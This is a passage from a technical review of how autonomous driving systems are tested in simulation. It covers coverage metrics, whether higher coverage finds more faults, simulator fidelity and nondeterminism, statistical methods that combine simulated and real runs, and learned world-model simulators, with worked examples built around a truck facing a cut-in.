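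Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, object that star discrepancy takes a lot of computation in many dimensions and doesn't account for what the system does. Their score instead adds at most one point for each visited state, and less if the state resembles an earlier one. In their example, states at 20 and 60 on a line from 0 to 100 score about 2, and a third state at 25 raises the score to only 2.595.

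The tester has to choose how far apart two states must be to count as different. Sheikhi and Bak represent each state by a bell curve, and a standard deviation of about 3 fits the numbers in the example. A completely filled line would then score 13.3, so the three states cover 20% of it. With a standard deviation of 6, the same three states would cover 35%.

### Counting types of situation

Another approach is to list the types of situation that a system may meet and count how many the tests include. Alexander and colleagues proposed this in 2015 under the name situation coverage. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) describe two practical requirements from that proposal. First, the result must be a percentage, which rules out kilometres driven and scenarios simulated, because they have no upper limit, and failures found, because nobody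 knows how many there are. Second, 100% must be attainable under realistic conditions. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that counting concrete scenarios will not work, because there are virtually infinitely many.

Sifakis makes a similar complaint about manufacturers that cite their simulated miles. He says the figure has no technical value unless they explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones.

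*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines scenario classes by features such as "oncoming traffic" or "pedestrian crossing". Three independent yes/no features give 2³ = 8 classes, so a recording that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them. Real features depend on one another (overtaking requires more than one lane, for example), so the paper arranges the features in a tree and counts only the combinations that the tree allows.

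They applied this to 100 simulated drives of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles on randomly chosen maps. They treated every vehicle in turn as the one under test, which turned 8.3 hours of simulated time into 1,104 hours of driving. They cut this driving into 113,767 segments, then classified the same segments by different groups of features.

| Features used to define the classes | Possible classes observed |
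|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environmental conditions and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features together | 26% |

Every row describes the same driving, so a coverage figure means little without its list of features. Even the bottom row might never reach 100%, because the total may include combinations that cannot occur.

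Knowing which combinations of features never occurred is more useful than knowing the percentage covered. With all features combined, 3,702 classes never occurred, which is too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five. One was a stop sign in heavy traffic, which a tester could easily set up. They also found that 75% of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes observed for roads and other road users, so more random driving would mostly repeat situations already covered.

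### Tags, and a full score on the motorway

De Gelder and colleagues measure how well a collection of recorded scenarios covers an ODD. They sort the scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", and label each scenario with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle behind". If $N(L, C)$ is the number of scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, the tag-based coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}_{tag}(n) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(L,\,C)} \min\left(1,\ \frac{N(L, C)}{n}\right)$$

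where the sum runs over all $K$ pairings of a tag with a category, and $n$ is how many examples the tester wants of each pairing. Examples beyond the first $n$ add nothing.

Suppose the truck's manufacturer has collected these recordings:

| Tag | Cut-in | Vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 14 | 25 |
| Low sun | 3 | 10 |
| Lorry involved | 8 | 40 |

For $n = 1$, coverage is 100% because all six pairings have an example. For $n = 10$, the capped counts are 10, 10, 3, 10, 8 and 10, which add up to 51 out of a possible 60, or 85%. For $n = 20$, coverage is 62.5%. Nine more recordings, seven of cut-ins in low sun and two of cut-ins that involve a lorry, would raise coverage for $n = 10$ to 100%. Even then, the collection might contain no cut-in at a gap below 10 metres, because no tag records the gap, and no lorry in the rain, because the formula considers only one tag at a time.

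De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common category, following a vehicle at a steady speed, had 102,308 examples, while cut-ins had 2,992 and merges into an occupied lane had 819. The 18 tags described the type, position, relative speed and movements of the surrounding vehicles.

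For $n = 10$, the tag-based coverage was 100%, because even the rarest of the 180 pairings had 12 examples. For $n = 100$, the published counts give 96.6%, because nine pairings have fewer than 100 examples. Eight of these are in the two rarest categories, in which the vehicle under test changes lanes.

They also asked how much of the recorded driving the ten categories described. Their time-based coverage uses $M(t)$, the number of scenarios in progress at time $t$, out of all recorded times $\mathcal{T}$:

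$$\text{Coverage}_{time}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min(n, M(t))$$

For $n = 1$, this was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the time, either no vehicle was doing anything on the list or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings.

So neither full score shows that the recordings include everything that matters, because each measures coverage only against its own list. The first list has 18 tags, none of which concerns weather, light or road layout, and the second now includes a catch-all category. De Gelder and colleagues note that very general categories, such as "driving on a motorway", would also give full time coverage while leaving out important details, such as the path of another vehicle.

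Their third measure, the share of nearby road users that have a main role in at least one scenario, is harder to satisfy with a catch-all category. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share was 100% within 10 metres, but at 15 metres some vehicles in front of the one being followed were missing, mostly in traffic jams. These vehicles can matter, because when one of them brakes hard, the vehicle in between often has to brake too. Coverage was much lower for vehicles in other lanes, and no category gave a main role to a vehicle two lanes away.

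Improving one measure can also worsen another. Adding rare categories makes it easier to account for all the recorded driving, but it also creates tag and category pairings with few examples. Mistakes in the automatic labelling also affect the results, since detecting scenarios that never happened raises the time and actor scores.

### Covering a requirement

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, the vehicle must do that". A run in which the "if" part, or precondition, never comes true satisfies the requirement without testing it. The braking car satisfied the United Nations cut-in rule in this way. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the different ways tests make a precondition come true.

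One of their requirements applies when a car starts to follow another vehicle too closely. That state combines three conditions: the car is too close, in the same lane and behind. Just before it begins, at least one of the three must be false, which can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways. Four of these are physically possible. The main measure is then

$$\text{Coverage}_{spec} = \frac{\text{feasible configurations that occurred in at least one run}}{\text{all feasible configurations}}$$

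A second measure counts only cases where a single condition changes, so that the other conditions cannot mask a fault linked to it. The third and coarsest measure records only whether any configuration occurred.

STADA derives the configurations from the requirement's formal text. For each one, it places the vehicles in a matching starting position and plans routes that should make the precondition true. Saha and colleagues tested it on two learned driving systems, using requirements from Virginia's traffic law with 15 feasible configurations in total. Each method was allowed 80 simulations per driving system.

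| Method | Configurations covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles placed at random | 2 or 3, depending on the driving system |
| Ten times as many vehicles placed at random | 5 |
| Scenarios written by a language model | 1 or 2, depending on the driving system |
| STADA | 12 |

STADA needed 10 to 12 simulations to pass the best alternative's final score. The language-model comparison is weak evidence about current models. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted once per requirement. GPT-4 produced a working program for only three of the eight requirements, and the researchers counted the missing runs as empty.

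The configurations that STADA missed show why 100% coverage can be unattainable. One required two vehicles to enter a junction within the same twentieth of a second. When the researchers relaxed this condition, STADA covered the configuration with both driving systems. Another required the tested car to overtake in the oncoming lane, which neither driving system did, even when the planned route led there. The attainable coverage therefore depends on both the tests and the behaviour of the system under test.

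A coverage criterion derived from a requirement also misses whatever the requirement leaves out. For example, the United Nations cut-in rule does not address cut-ins with a braking car, so a tester could reach 100% coverage without running any.

### Traffic as graphs

Lists of tags become awkward when the number of vehicles varies. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each traffic scene as a graph, with a node for every road user and edges for relations such as "follows", "neighbours" and "comes towards". The car and the truck are neighbours before the truck cuts in, and the car follows the truck afterwards.

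They defined 18 small graphs, or archetypes, for common situations, and a program checked whether each one appeared within larger scenes. Extra vehicles elsewhere in a scene don't prevent a match. Node coverage, the share of road users that the archetypes account for, was 62%. As with de Gelder and colleagues' categories, this figure depends partly on the list, so defining more archetypes could raise it.

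The more informative comparison, by Mühlenstädt and Bause, measured 2,050 randomly generated scenes from the CARLA simulator against 17,000 scenes from recordings of real traffic in six American cities.

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following, with oncoming traffic, at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |
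| One vehicle simply following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

They also compared speeds within each archetype. They counted a speed range as a gap if it made up at least 0.5% of the real data but its share of the simulated data was less than 15% of its share of the real data. In an archetype with a leading and a neighbouring vehicle, the simulator seldom had the neighbour driving at 12 to 15 m/s. This check is important because two cut-ins with the same graph can leave 8 and 40 metres between the vehicles, and only one may be dangerous.

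To compare scenes without predefined patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. A tester can then look for regions with many real scenes and no simulated ones. Such regions are harder to interpret, because the network's measure of similarity may not reflect what matters for safety.

Testers can use this kind of coverage to find missing patterns. But even a simulated set that matched recorded traffic perfectly would contain very few dangerous situations, so testers would still need a search or importance sampling to produce them.

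### Counting neurons

All of these criteria describe the traffic or the inputs. For conventional software, engineers more often count parts of the program, such as the share of its lines that the tests execute. Pei and colleagues transferred this idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $\tau$ for at least one test input:

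$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > \tau \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $T$ is the set of test inputs and $N$ the set of neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons. One image activates the first and second, and another activates the second and third, so coverage is 75%. A third image that activates only the fourth raises it to 100%, although the tests have produced just three of the 16 possible on/off patterns.

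The total is the number of neurons, so setting it requires no judgement. But some neurons may never activate for any realistic input, and a high score can require little testing. If the truck's camera takes ten images per second, one hour of simulated driving produces 36,000 images, which may activate nearly every neuron that ordinary traffic can activate. Finer criteria divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

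In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation, on natural inputs, between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. They suspected that earlier successes with coverage criteria came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are built to fool the network, and not from the coverage.

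In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests specifically to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular output classes.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), Yuan, Pang and Wang accept much of this criticism, but they blame counting neurons one at a time. Their alternative measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. It correlated with the diversity of the test set, and tests guided by it exposed more varied errors. This is a reasonable defence of looking inside the network, but it leaves open whether those errors would make a vehicle unsafe. In the emergency-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, some failures to detect a car led to a collision and others made no difference.

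### Whether higher scores find more faults

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and contain more failures. On average, 200 random runs contain twice as many failures as 100 and fill more cells, even if the cells are unrelated to the failures. A fair comparison between test sets therefore has to use the same number of runs, or at least the same computing time.

Adimoolam and colleagues came close to such a comparison on two simulated systems, an engine controller and an automatic gearbox. They gave each method a time limit and repeated the search with four random seeds.

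| Method | Engine controller: searches that found a failure | Gearbox: searches that found a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, only in empty cells | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Local search for low robustness | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Coverage, robustness and local search combined | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The combined method first divides the input space into regions with higher and lower average robustness. It samples from empty cells, giving equal weight to poorly covered regions and regions with low robustness, and then starts local searches from the worst points. Coverage plausibly helps here by moving the search out of local minima.

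However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The engine controller's input space had ten dimensions, each divided into ten cells, which makes 10 billion cells. A random test would almost never land in an occupied cell, so the first row is practically plain random testing. Measuring what coverage contributes would have required running the combined method again with the weight on coverage set to zero. Four seeds are also too few for firm conclusions.

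A more recent comparison found that coverage can rise while the number of useful tests falls, and vice versa. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated a vehicle on a straight 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians. Six kinds of program controlled the pedestrians, from random movement to reinforcement learning, and each ran in five series of 100 tests. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the vehicle's path while the vehicle could still avoid a collision.

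| Pedestrian behaviour | Interesting tests, one pedestrian | Interesting tests, five pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Crosses at a random moment | 5.6% | 29.8% |
| Crosses when the vehicle is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Plans ahead to get close to the vehicle | 14.1% | 37.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |

With few pedestrians, the programs that made more deliberate decisions produced more interesting tests but had lower situation coverage. Random movement had high coverage because the pedestrians wandered into many different positions, most of which had no effect on the vehicle. Part of this contrast arose because the simulator ended each test as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more deliberate programs less time to produce new situations. Franco-Vivo did not record whether the vehicle passed the tests, so the study does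 not measure faults.

Other studies compare methods by their coverage but do not show whether higher coverage means finding more failures. Saha and colleagues count configurations but not broken traffic rules. Sheikhi and Bak's test generator had a coverage score of 5,500 on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, compared with 2,300 for the better of two alternatives. One of the alternatives was designed to find failures, but the comparison does not include how many failures each method found.

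The evidence for *t*-way coverage is better. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, it predicted fault detection in conventional programs. Cody and colleagues also linked it to accuracy in a study of digit classifiers, but only when the list of factors was well chosen.

A tester can check whether a coverage criterion works for a particular system without running new simulations. Suppose 2,000 finished runs of the truck include 60 failures that fall into eight failure modes. The tester draws 1,000 random subsets of 100 runs each and, for each subset, computes the coverage and counts the failure modes. If the subsets with higher coverage do not contain more failure modes, the criterion is a poor guide for choosing tests. Counting failure modes is better than counting failures because a subset can contain 20 versions of the same collision. The check can only use known failures. Adding a new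 one would mean planting a fault and repeating all 2,000 runs, which would take 26 hours on one machine.

### Whether a good criterion is possible

Sifakis argues that nobody can define simple and relevant coverage criteria for autonomous vehicles like those engineers use for conventional software and hardware. Rules such as "execute every branch" work because engineers understand the parts of a program, but a neural network has no parts they can meaningfully analyse. He also points to the enormous number of combinations of road layouts and traffic situations.

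The people who build coverage criteria claim less for them than this dispute might suggest. De Gelder and colleagues say that full coverage is not always possible or necessary, and they leave open what score would be high enough. Sifakis wants criteria, based on statistics of real traffic, for choosing scenarios that cover all hazardous situations with high probability. The motorway study and the graph comparison are early steps toward this, although both measure what is common in traffic more than what is hazardous.

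On the evidence so far, Sifakis is right that none of these scores can show that a vehicle is safe enough. But the criteria have been useful for finding omissions, and for this purpose the list of gaps is more useful than the percentage. They revealed that a quarter of motorway driving fit no category, that a simulator hardly ever produced a common manoeuvre at junctions, and that the combination of stop signs and heavy traffic was missing.

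An AI driving system can pass a hard test and fail an easier version of it, for example one with fewer vehicles or longer distances. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which this happened, and notes that testers often assume it won't. If that assumption held for the truck, a pass at the shortest of five gaps would also cover the four longer ones, and the ten-factor grid would shrink from 9.8 million scenarios to 2 million. The assumption does hold for the truck's braking, but its perception network may recognise a car at 8 metres and miss the same car at 40, so the tester has to test the longer gaps too.

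## Checking that simulated results hold in the real world

The passes, failures and coverage scores described so far come from simulators. They apply to real vehicles only if the simulator has enough fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the real effects that matter to the test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is more forgiving than reality creates false confidence, because some failures of the real system never appear in it. Flaws in the simulator also cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on defects that the real vehicle does not have.

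A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the real world found that about three quarters tried to narrow it, mostly by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely simulated sensor data match real data and how the vehicle behaves. More realistic images alone do not show that a truck which passes a simulated test would pass the same test on a road.

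### How detail adds to the explosion

A detailed simulator renders camera images and laser returns and computes the forces on the tyres. A simpler one usually leaves out the sensors, gives the driving software the true position of every object, and moves the vehicles by simple geometry. In the simpler simulator, the truck recognises the merging car without the usual 0.6-second delay, so it needs a gap of only 3.1 metres behind a car travelling at a steady speed, instead of 6.4. Every cut-in between those two distances passes in the simpler simulator and ends in a collision in the detailed one. Running more tests in the simpler simulator would not reveal these collisions. A perception error model could add the delay to the simpler simulator, but only if someone has measured the delay.

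The detailed simulator takes longer per run, but most of the added computing time comes from having more factors to vary. Three of the ten factors in the cut-in grid (the car's type, the spray and the height of the sun) mainly affect what the sensors pick up, so a simulator without sensors can ignore them. That reduces the grid by a factor of 125, from 9,765,625 scenarios to 5⁷ = 78,125. If each run also takes a quarter of the time, one machine can finish the grid in 11 days instead of 14.6 years. But the omitted factors are also the ones most likely to make the perception network fail.

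### Screening cases with a cheap simulator

A tester can run every case in the faster simulator and repeat only the doubtful ones in the detailed one. Selecting them by their safety margin is safer than selecting them by whether they passed. With a perception delay of at most one second, only gaps below 8.6 metres need detailed simulation, as calculated earlier. These cases have less than 5.5 metres to spare in the faster simulator. They make up about 130 of 2,000 cut-ins with gaps spread evenly between 5 and 60 metres. At 12 seconds per run in the faster simulator and 47 in the detailed one, the whole job takes about 8 hours, compared with 26 for running every case in the detailed simulator.

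In case some delays are longer, the tester should also run a random sample of the other 1,870 cut-ins in the detailed simulator. If the sample has 100 cut-ins and all of them pass, then by the 3/N rule, up to 3% of the 1,870, or 56 cut-ins, could still be missed failures.

Baheri (2023), in *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation*, describes a search that learns how robustness scores in a low-fidelity simulator relate to those in a high-fidelity one, so that low-fidelity runs help predict where high-fidelity runs will fail. In tests on three learned controllers, the search reduced computation by up to 24%. Adding a medium-fidelity simulator was most useful when it resembled the high-fidelity one. If the low-fidelity simulator needs far less computation than the high-fidelity one, the search uses it more often, and the failures the search finds may be less reliable.

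*SimFusion* instead uses a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators' verdicts will agree. The tester first trains it on a sample of scenarios run in both simulators. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator only if the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8. The researchers tested this on two open-source driving systems. Autoware Mini faced a crossing pedestrian and a cut-in, and FrenetiX changed lanes on a motorway. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. All methods had the same time limit in each scenario.

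| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Detailed simulator plus a statistical approximation of its scores | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

In the cut-in scenario, the fast simulator completed about 610 runs per search and found no confirmed failures. The detailed simulator found 129 in about half as many runs.

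Before these searches, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most scenarios were safe, so nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The published precision and recall figures imply that simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated failures would have agreed in about 77% and 67% of cases respectively, so the fast simulator's verdict gave almost no information about the detailed one's.

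The classifier also explains only a small part of SimFusion's success. SimFusion found just 17% more failures than choosing the simulator at random for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found roughly twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. When the researchers reran a sample of the fast simulator's passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane change. Screening with the fast simulator is useful for collecting failures, but a pass there is poor evidence of safety.

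### Same settings, different outcome

The same simulator can produce different outcomes for the same scenario. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA with identical settings. The outcome changed between runs in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, although the driving system and the scenarios were also different.

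For the CARLA figure, the researchers counted two outcomes as different if the number of violations of any requirement differed, so one collision and two collisions were different outcomes even though both were failures. Results varied most for driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic and for colliding with other vehicles. One of the least stable scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash that stopped the tested vehicle. In another, the other car was still slightly behind when it changed lanes, and the tested vehicle recovered from a milder collision and finished the route.

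In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor data, so most of the variation began when the simulator set up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that parallel tasks finishing in a different order and rounding errors also contribute. Fixing the random seed does not remove these effects. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists similar causes of variation for a small mobile robot, including communication delays and differences in how long its neural network takes to respond.

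Earlier studies had noticed this instability on a smaller scale or treated it as a nuisance. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) describes a junction scenario repeated ten times in each of several set-ups. In one run, the vehicle left its course and drove in a circle. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports unstable results in 1% to 5% of tests, which the researchers removed from their data. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that instability was common across two simulators and five test set-ups.

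Results that vary between runs make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a cut-in ended in a collision in 30% of runs before a software change. The new version has to pass nine runs in a row before the chance that the old one would have done the same falls below 5%. In a search, the lowest of 2,000 noisy margins is partly due to bad luck, so the tester should repeat the most dangerous runs before reporting them. Even with ten repetitions, a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing.

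A 30% collision rate that results from the simulator's rounding errors is not an estimate of the collision rate on the road, because nobody fitted those errors to recorded traffic. Some of the variation they cause may still resemble real traffic, where no two cut-ins are identical.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting only the results on which several simulators agree. This removes many failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it can also remove real failures that only one of the simulators is detailed enough to show. In the SimFusion comparison, requiring agreement would have kept only the 1.7% of scenarios that failed in both simulators.

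### Repeating the tests with a real vehicle

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car on indoor tracks to find where simulation and reality differ. They compared pure simulation, fully real driving and two partly simulated set-ups. In one, the real car drove on the track while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, often called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

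One of the two driving systems used a camera and a neural network that turned images directly into steering and speed. The other detected obstacles with a laser sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Track | Driving system | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
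| Obstacles on and after a bend | Laser | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 failed | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Laser | 0 of 3 failed | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the next two show false confidence. On an easier track, no system failed in any set-up, so comparing results only on easy tests would have suggested that simulation was accurate.

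The camera network had learned only from real images, which probably explains the false alarm. For a learned component, the simulator's graphics are themselves an unfamiliar condition. The effect was reversed in the unfamiliar room, where the simulated images lacked whatever confused the network in the real room.

To find the cause of the laser system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded. The average difference between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, although the simulated car's turning circle to the left was 45% too small. Errors in the sensor data therefore mattered more than errors in the vehicle model, at least on this track.

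With so few tests, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 about one time in 13, even if simulation and reality had the same failure rate. Physical tests on an indoor model car also do not by themselves show how a loaded truck would behave. But the results support using mixed reality for the dangerous cases. A real truck on an empty track could face a virtual car that cuts in 8 metres ahead, with no one at risk. Such runs take place in real time and need a real truck, so a tester can do perhaps hundreds of them, compared with thousands or millions in simulation.

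### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The simplest statistical check compares failure rates. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants to be 95% sure that the true rates differ by no more than two percentage points. With these numbers, the probability is only 83%, and even an unlimited number of simulated runs would raise it only to 85%. If the rates stayed the same, the tester would need about 2,100 road scenarios to reach 95%.

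Equal failure rates also don't show that the same scenarios fail. The simulator might produce near misses in rain while the real ones happen in low sun. Newer methods therefore run some scenarios both in simulation and in the real world, and use the differences to correct the simulated results.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. The tester draws $n + N$ scenarios at random, simulates all of them, and also carries out $n$ of them in reality. If $Y_i$ is the real outcome of scenario $i$ and $f_i$ its simulated outcome, both between 0 and 1, the estimate of the real average is

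$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i$$

The second term is the simulated average, and the first corrects its bias. For a failure probability, each outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the truck's tester simulates 10,000 cut-ins and finds near misses in 5% of them. The tester then stages 100 of the same cut-ins on a track. Eight of the 100 are near misses on the track and six are near misses in simulation, so the tester adds the difference of 2 percentage points to the simulated 5% and estimates a real rate of 7%. If the six simulated near misses are among the eight real ones, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the track tests alone. Reaching that precision without the simulator would take about 375 track tests. But if none of the six matches a real one, the standard error is 3.7 points, which is higher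 than for the track tests alone.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time, with hundreds to thousands of extra simulations.

| Robot software and starting positions | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one task, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
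| General-purpose model, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows show that the simulator could predict that one starting position was harder than the others, but not which objects would cause trouble. Once that position was removed, the simulations added nothing useful. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because the extra simulations used a different collection of objects from the real trials.

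*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that this method works best with a simulator whose error is constant, even if the error is large. If a simulator overstates every margin by two metres, the correction removes the error completely. A simulator that is right on average but unpredictable in individual cases is much less useful. Pairing can be difficult because the tester has to recreate the same scenario in simulation and in the real world. A variant called X4Val uses learned predictions instead of paired runs, but its guarantee holds only for very large samples.

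The number of real runs needed also depends on the margin by which the system meets its limit. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) calls this margin the slack and notes that many safe systems have too little of it to pass within a fixed number of real runs. As a rule of thumb, halving the slack quadruples the number of runs needed.

The rarity of serious failures limits all of these methods. Suppose 100 paired cut-ins all pass on the track and in simulation. By the 3/N rule, the real truck might still fail in up to 3% of cut-ins that the simulator passes. More simulations cannot lower that limit, because it depends only on the paired runs. Reducing it to one in a million would take 3 million track tests. The methods are therefore better suited to near misses and hard braking than to fatal crashes.

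### Simulators that are neural networks

A learned simulator uses a neural network, often called a world model, to generate what the sensors would pick up next, given the recent past and the vehicle's latest action. A conventional simulator instead renders a scene that engineers built by hand. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and laser-scanner data. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce laser data in the form that its own vehicles record.

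Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the vehicle's driving actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can change the scene's layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and other road users' behaviour. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have picked up at the same place.

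Waymo's main argument for this technology is that it can simulate events that its fleet has rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a truck facing the wrong way. A simulator trained only on the company's own drives would have few or no examples of these events. The company also compares it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. These reconstructions break down when the simulated vehicle moves too far from the original route, because the cameras recorded no views from there. A generative model can generate the missing views. A more efficient version can also simulate longer scenes with much less computing.

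These are real advantages, but Waymo's announcement contains no figures on how often its driving software behaves the same in a generated scene as in the corresponding real one. Badithela and colleagues see learned video models as an attractive alternative to physics simulators, which take a lot of work to set up, but warn that the video models invent things and that accurate physics remains a major challenge for them. A small error can change a verdict. In the original 8-metre cut-in, the truck had 1.6 metres to spare. If the generated car jumped two metres closer between two images, the run would end in a collision that the truck did not cause.

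### Requested, realised and valid coverage

A learned simulator may not produce what the tester asked for. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might result in a daytime scene with only cars. *WM-Cov*, published in August 2026, therefore separates three sets of conditions: those the tester requested ($\Omega_{req}$), those that occurred in the generated runs ($\Omega_{real}$), and those for which at least one usable run remains after the removal of duplicates and artefacts ($\Omega_{valid}$). An artefact is an event caused by the simulator itself, such as an emergency stop at a gap in the digital map. The method compares the sets with three ratios:

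$$C_{req \to real} = \frac{|\Omega_{real} \cap \Omega_{req}|}{|\Omega_{req}|} \qquad C_{real \to valid} = \frac{|\Omega_{valid}|}{|\Omega_{real}|} \qquad C_{valid} = \frac{|\Omega_{valid} \cap \Omega_{req}|}{|\Omega_{req}|}$$

Suppose the truck's tester requests ten conditions. Eight of them occur, along with two that nobody requested. Usable runs remain for seven of the ten conditions that occurred, including six of the requested ones. The three ratios are then 80%, 70% and 60%. Counting only the requests would give 100% coverage.

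The researchers tried this with DriveArena, a simulator in which one program controls the traffic and a neural network called WorldDreamer generates the camera images. They tested two learned driving systems, UniAD and VAD, in runs of 5 and 7.5 seconds. Six text prompts described conditions such as fog at dawn with cyclists, or an aggressive cut-in. They made 15 requests for each combination of driving system, run length and prompt, for a total of 360.

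| Driving system | Length of run | Requests | Fully realised | Partly realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5 s | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| VAD | 5 s | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Total | | 360 | 304 | 56 |

No request failed completely, but longer runs were more often incomplete. The worst case was the 7.5-second runs of UniAD in ordinary cloudy weather, where the driving system produced no output. Counting those runs as safe because nothing crashed would have been a serious mistake. In a second trial on different routes, 80 requests produced 74 full and 6 partial runs.

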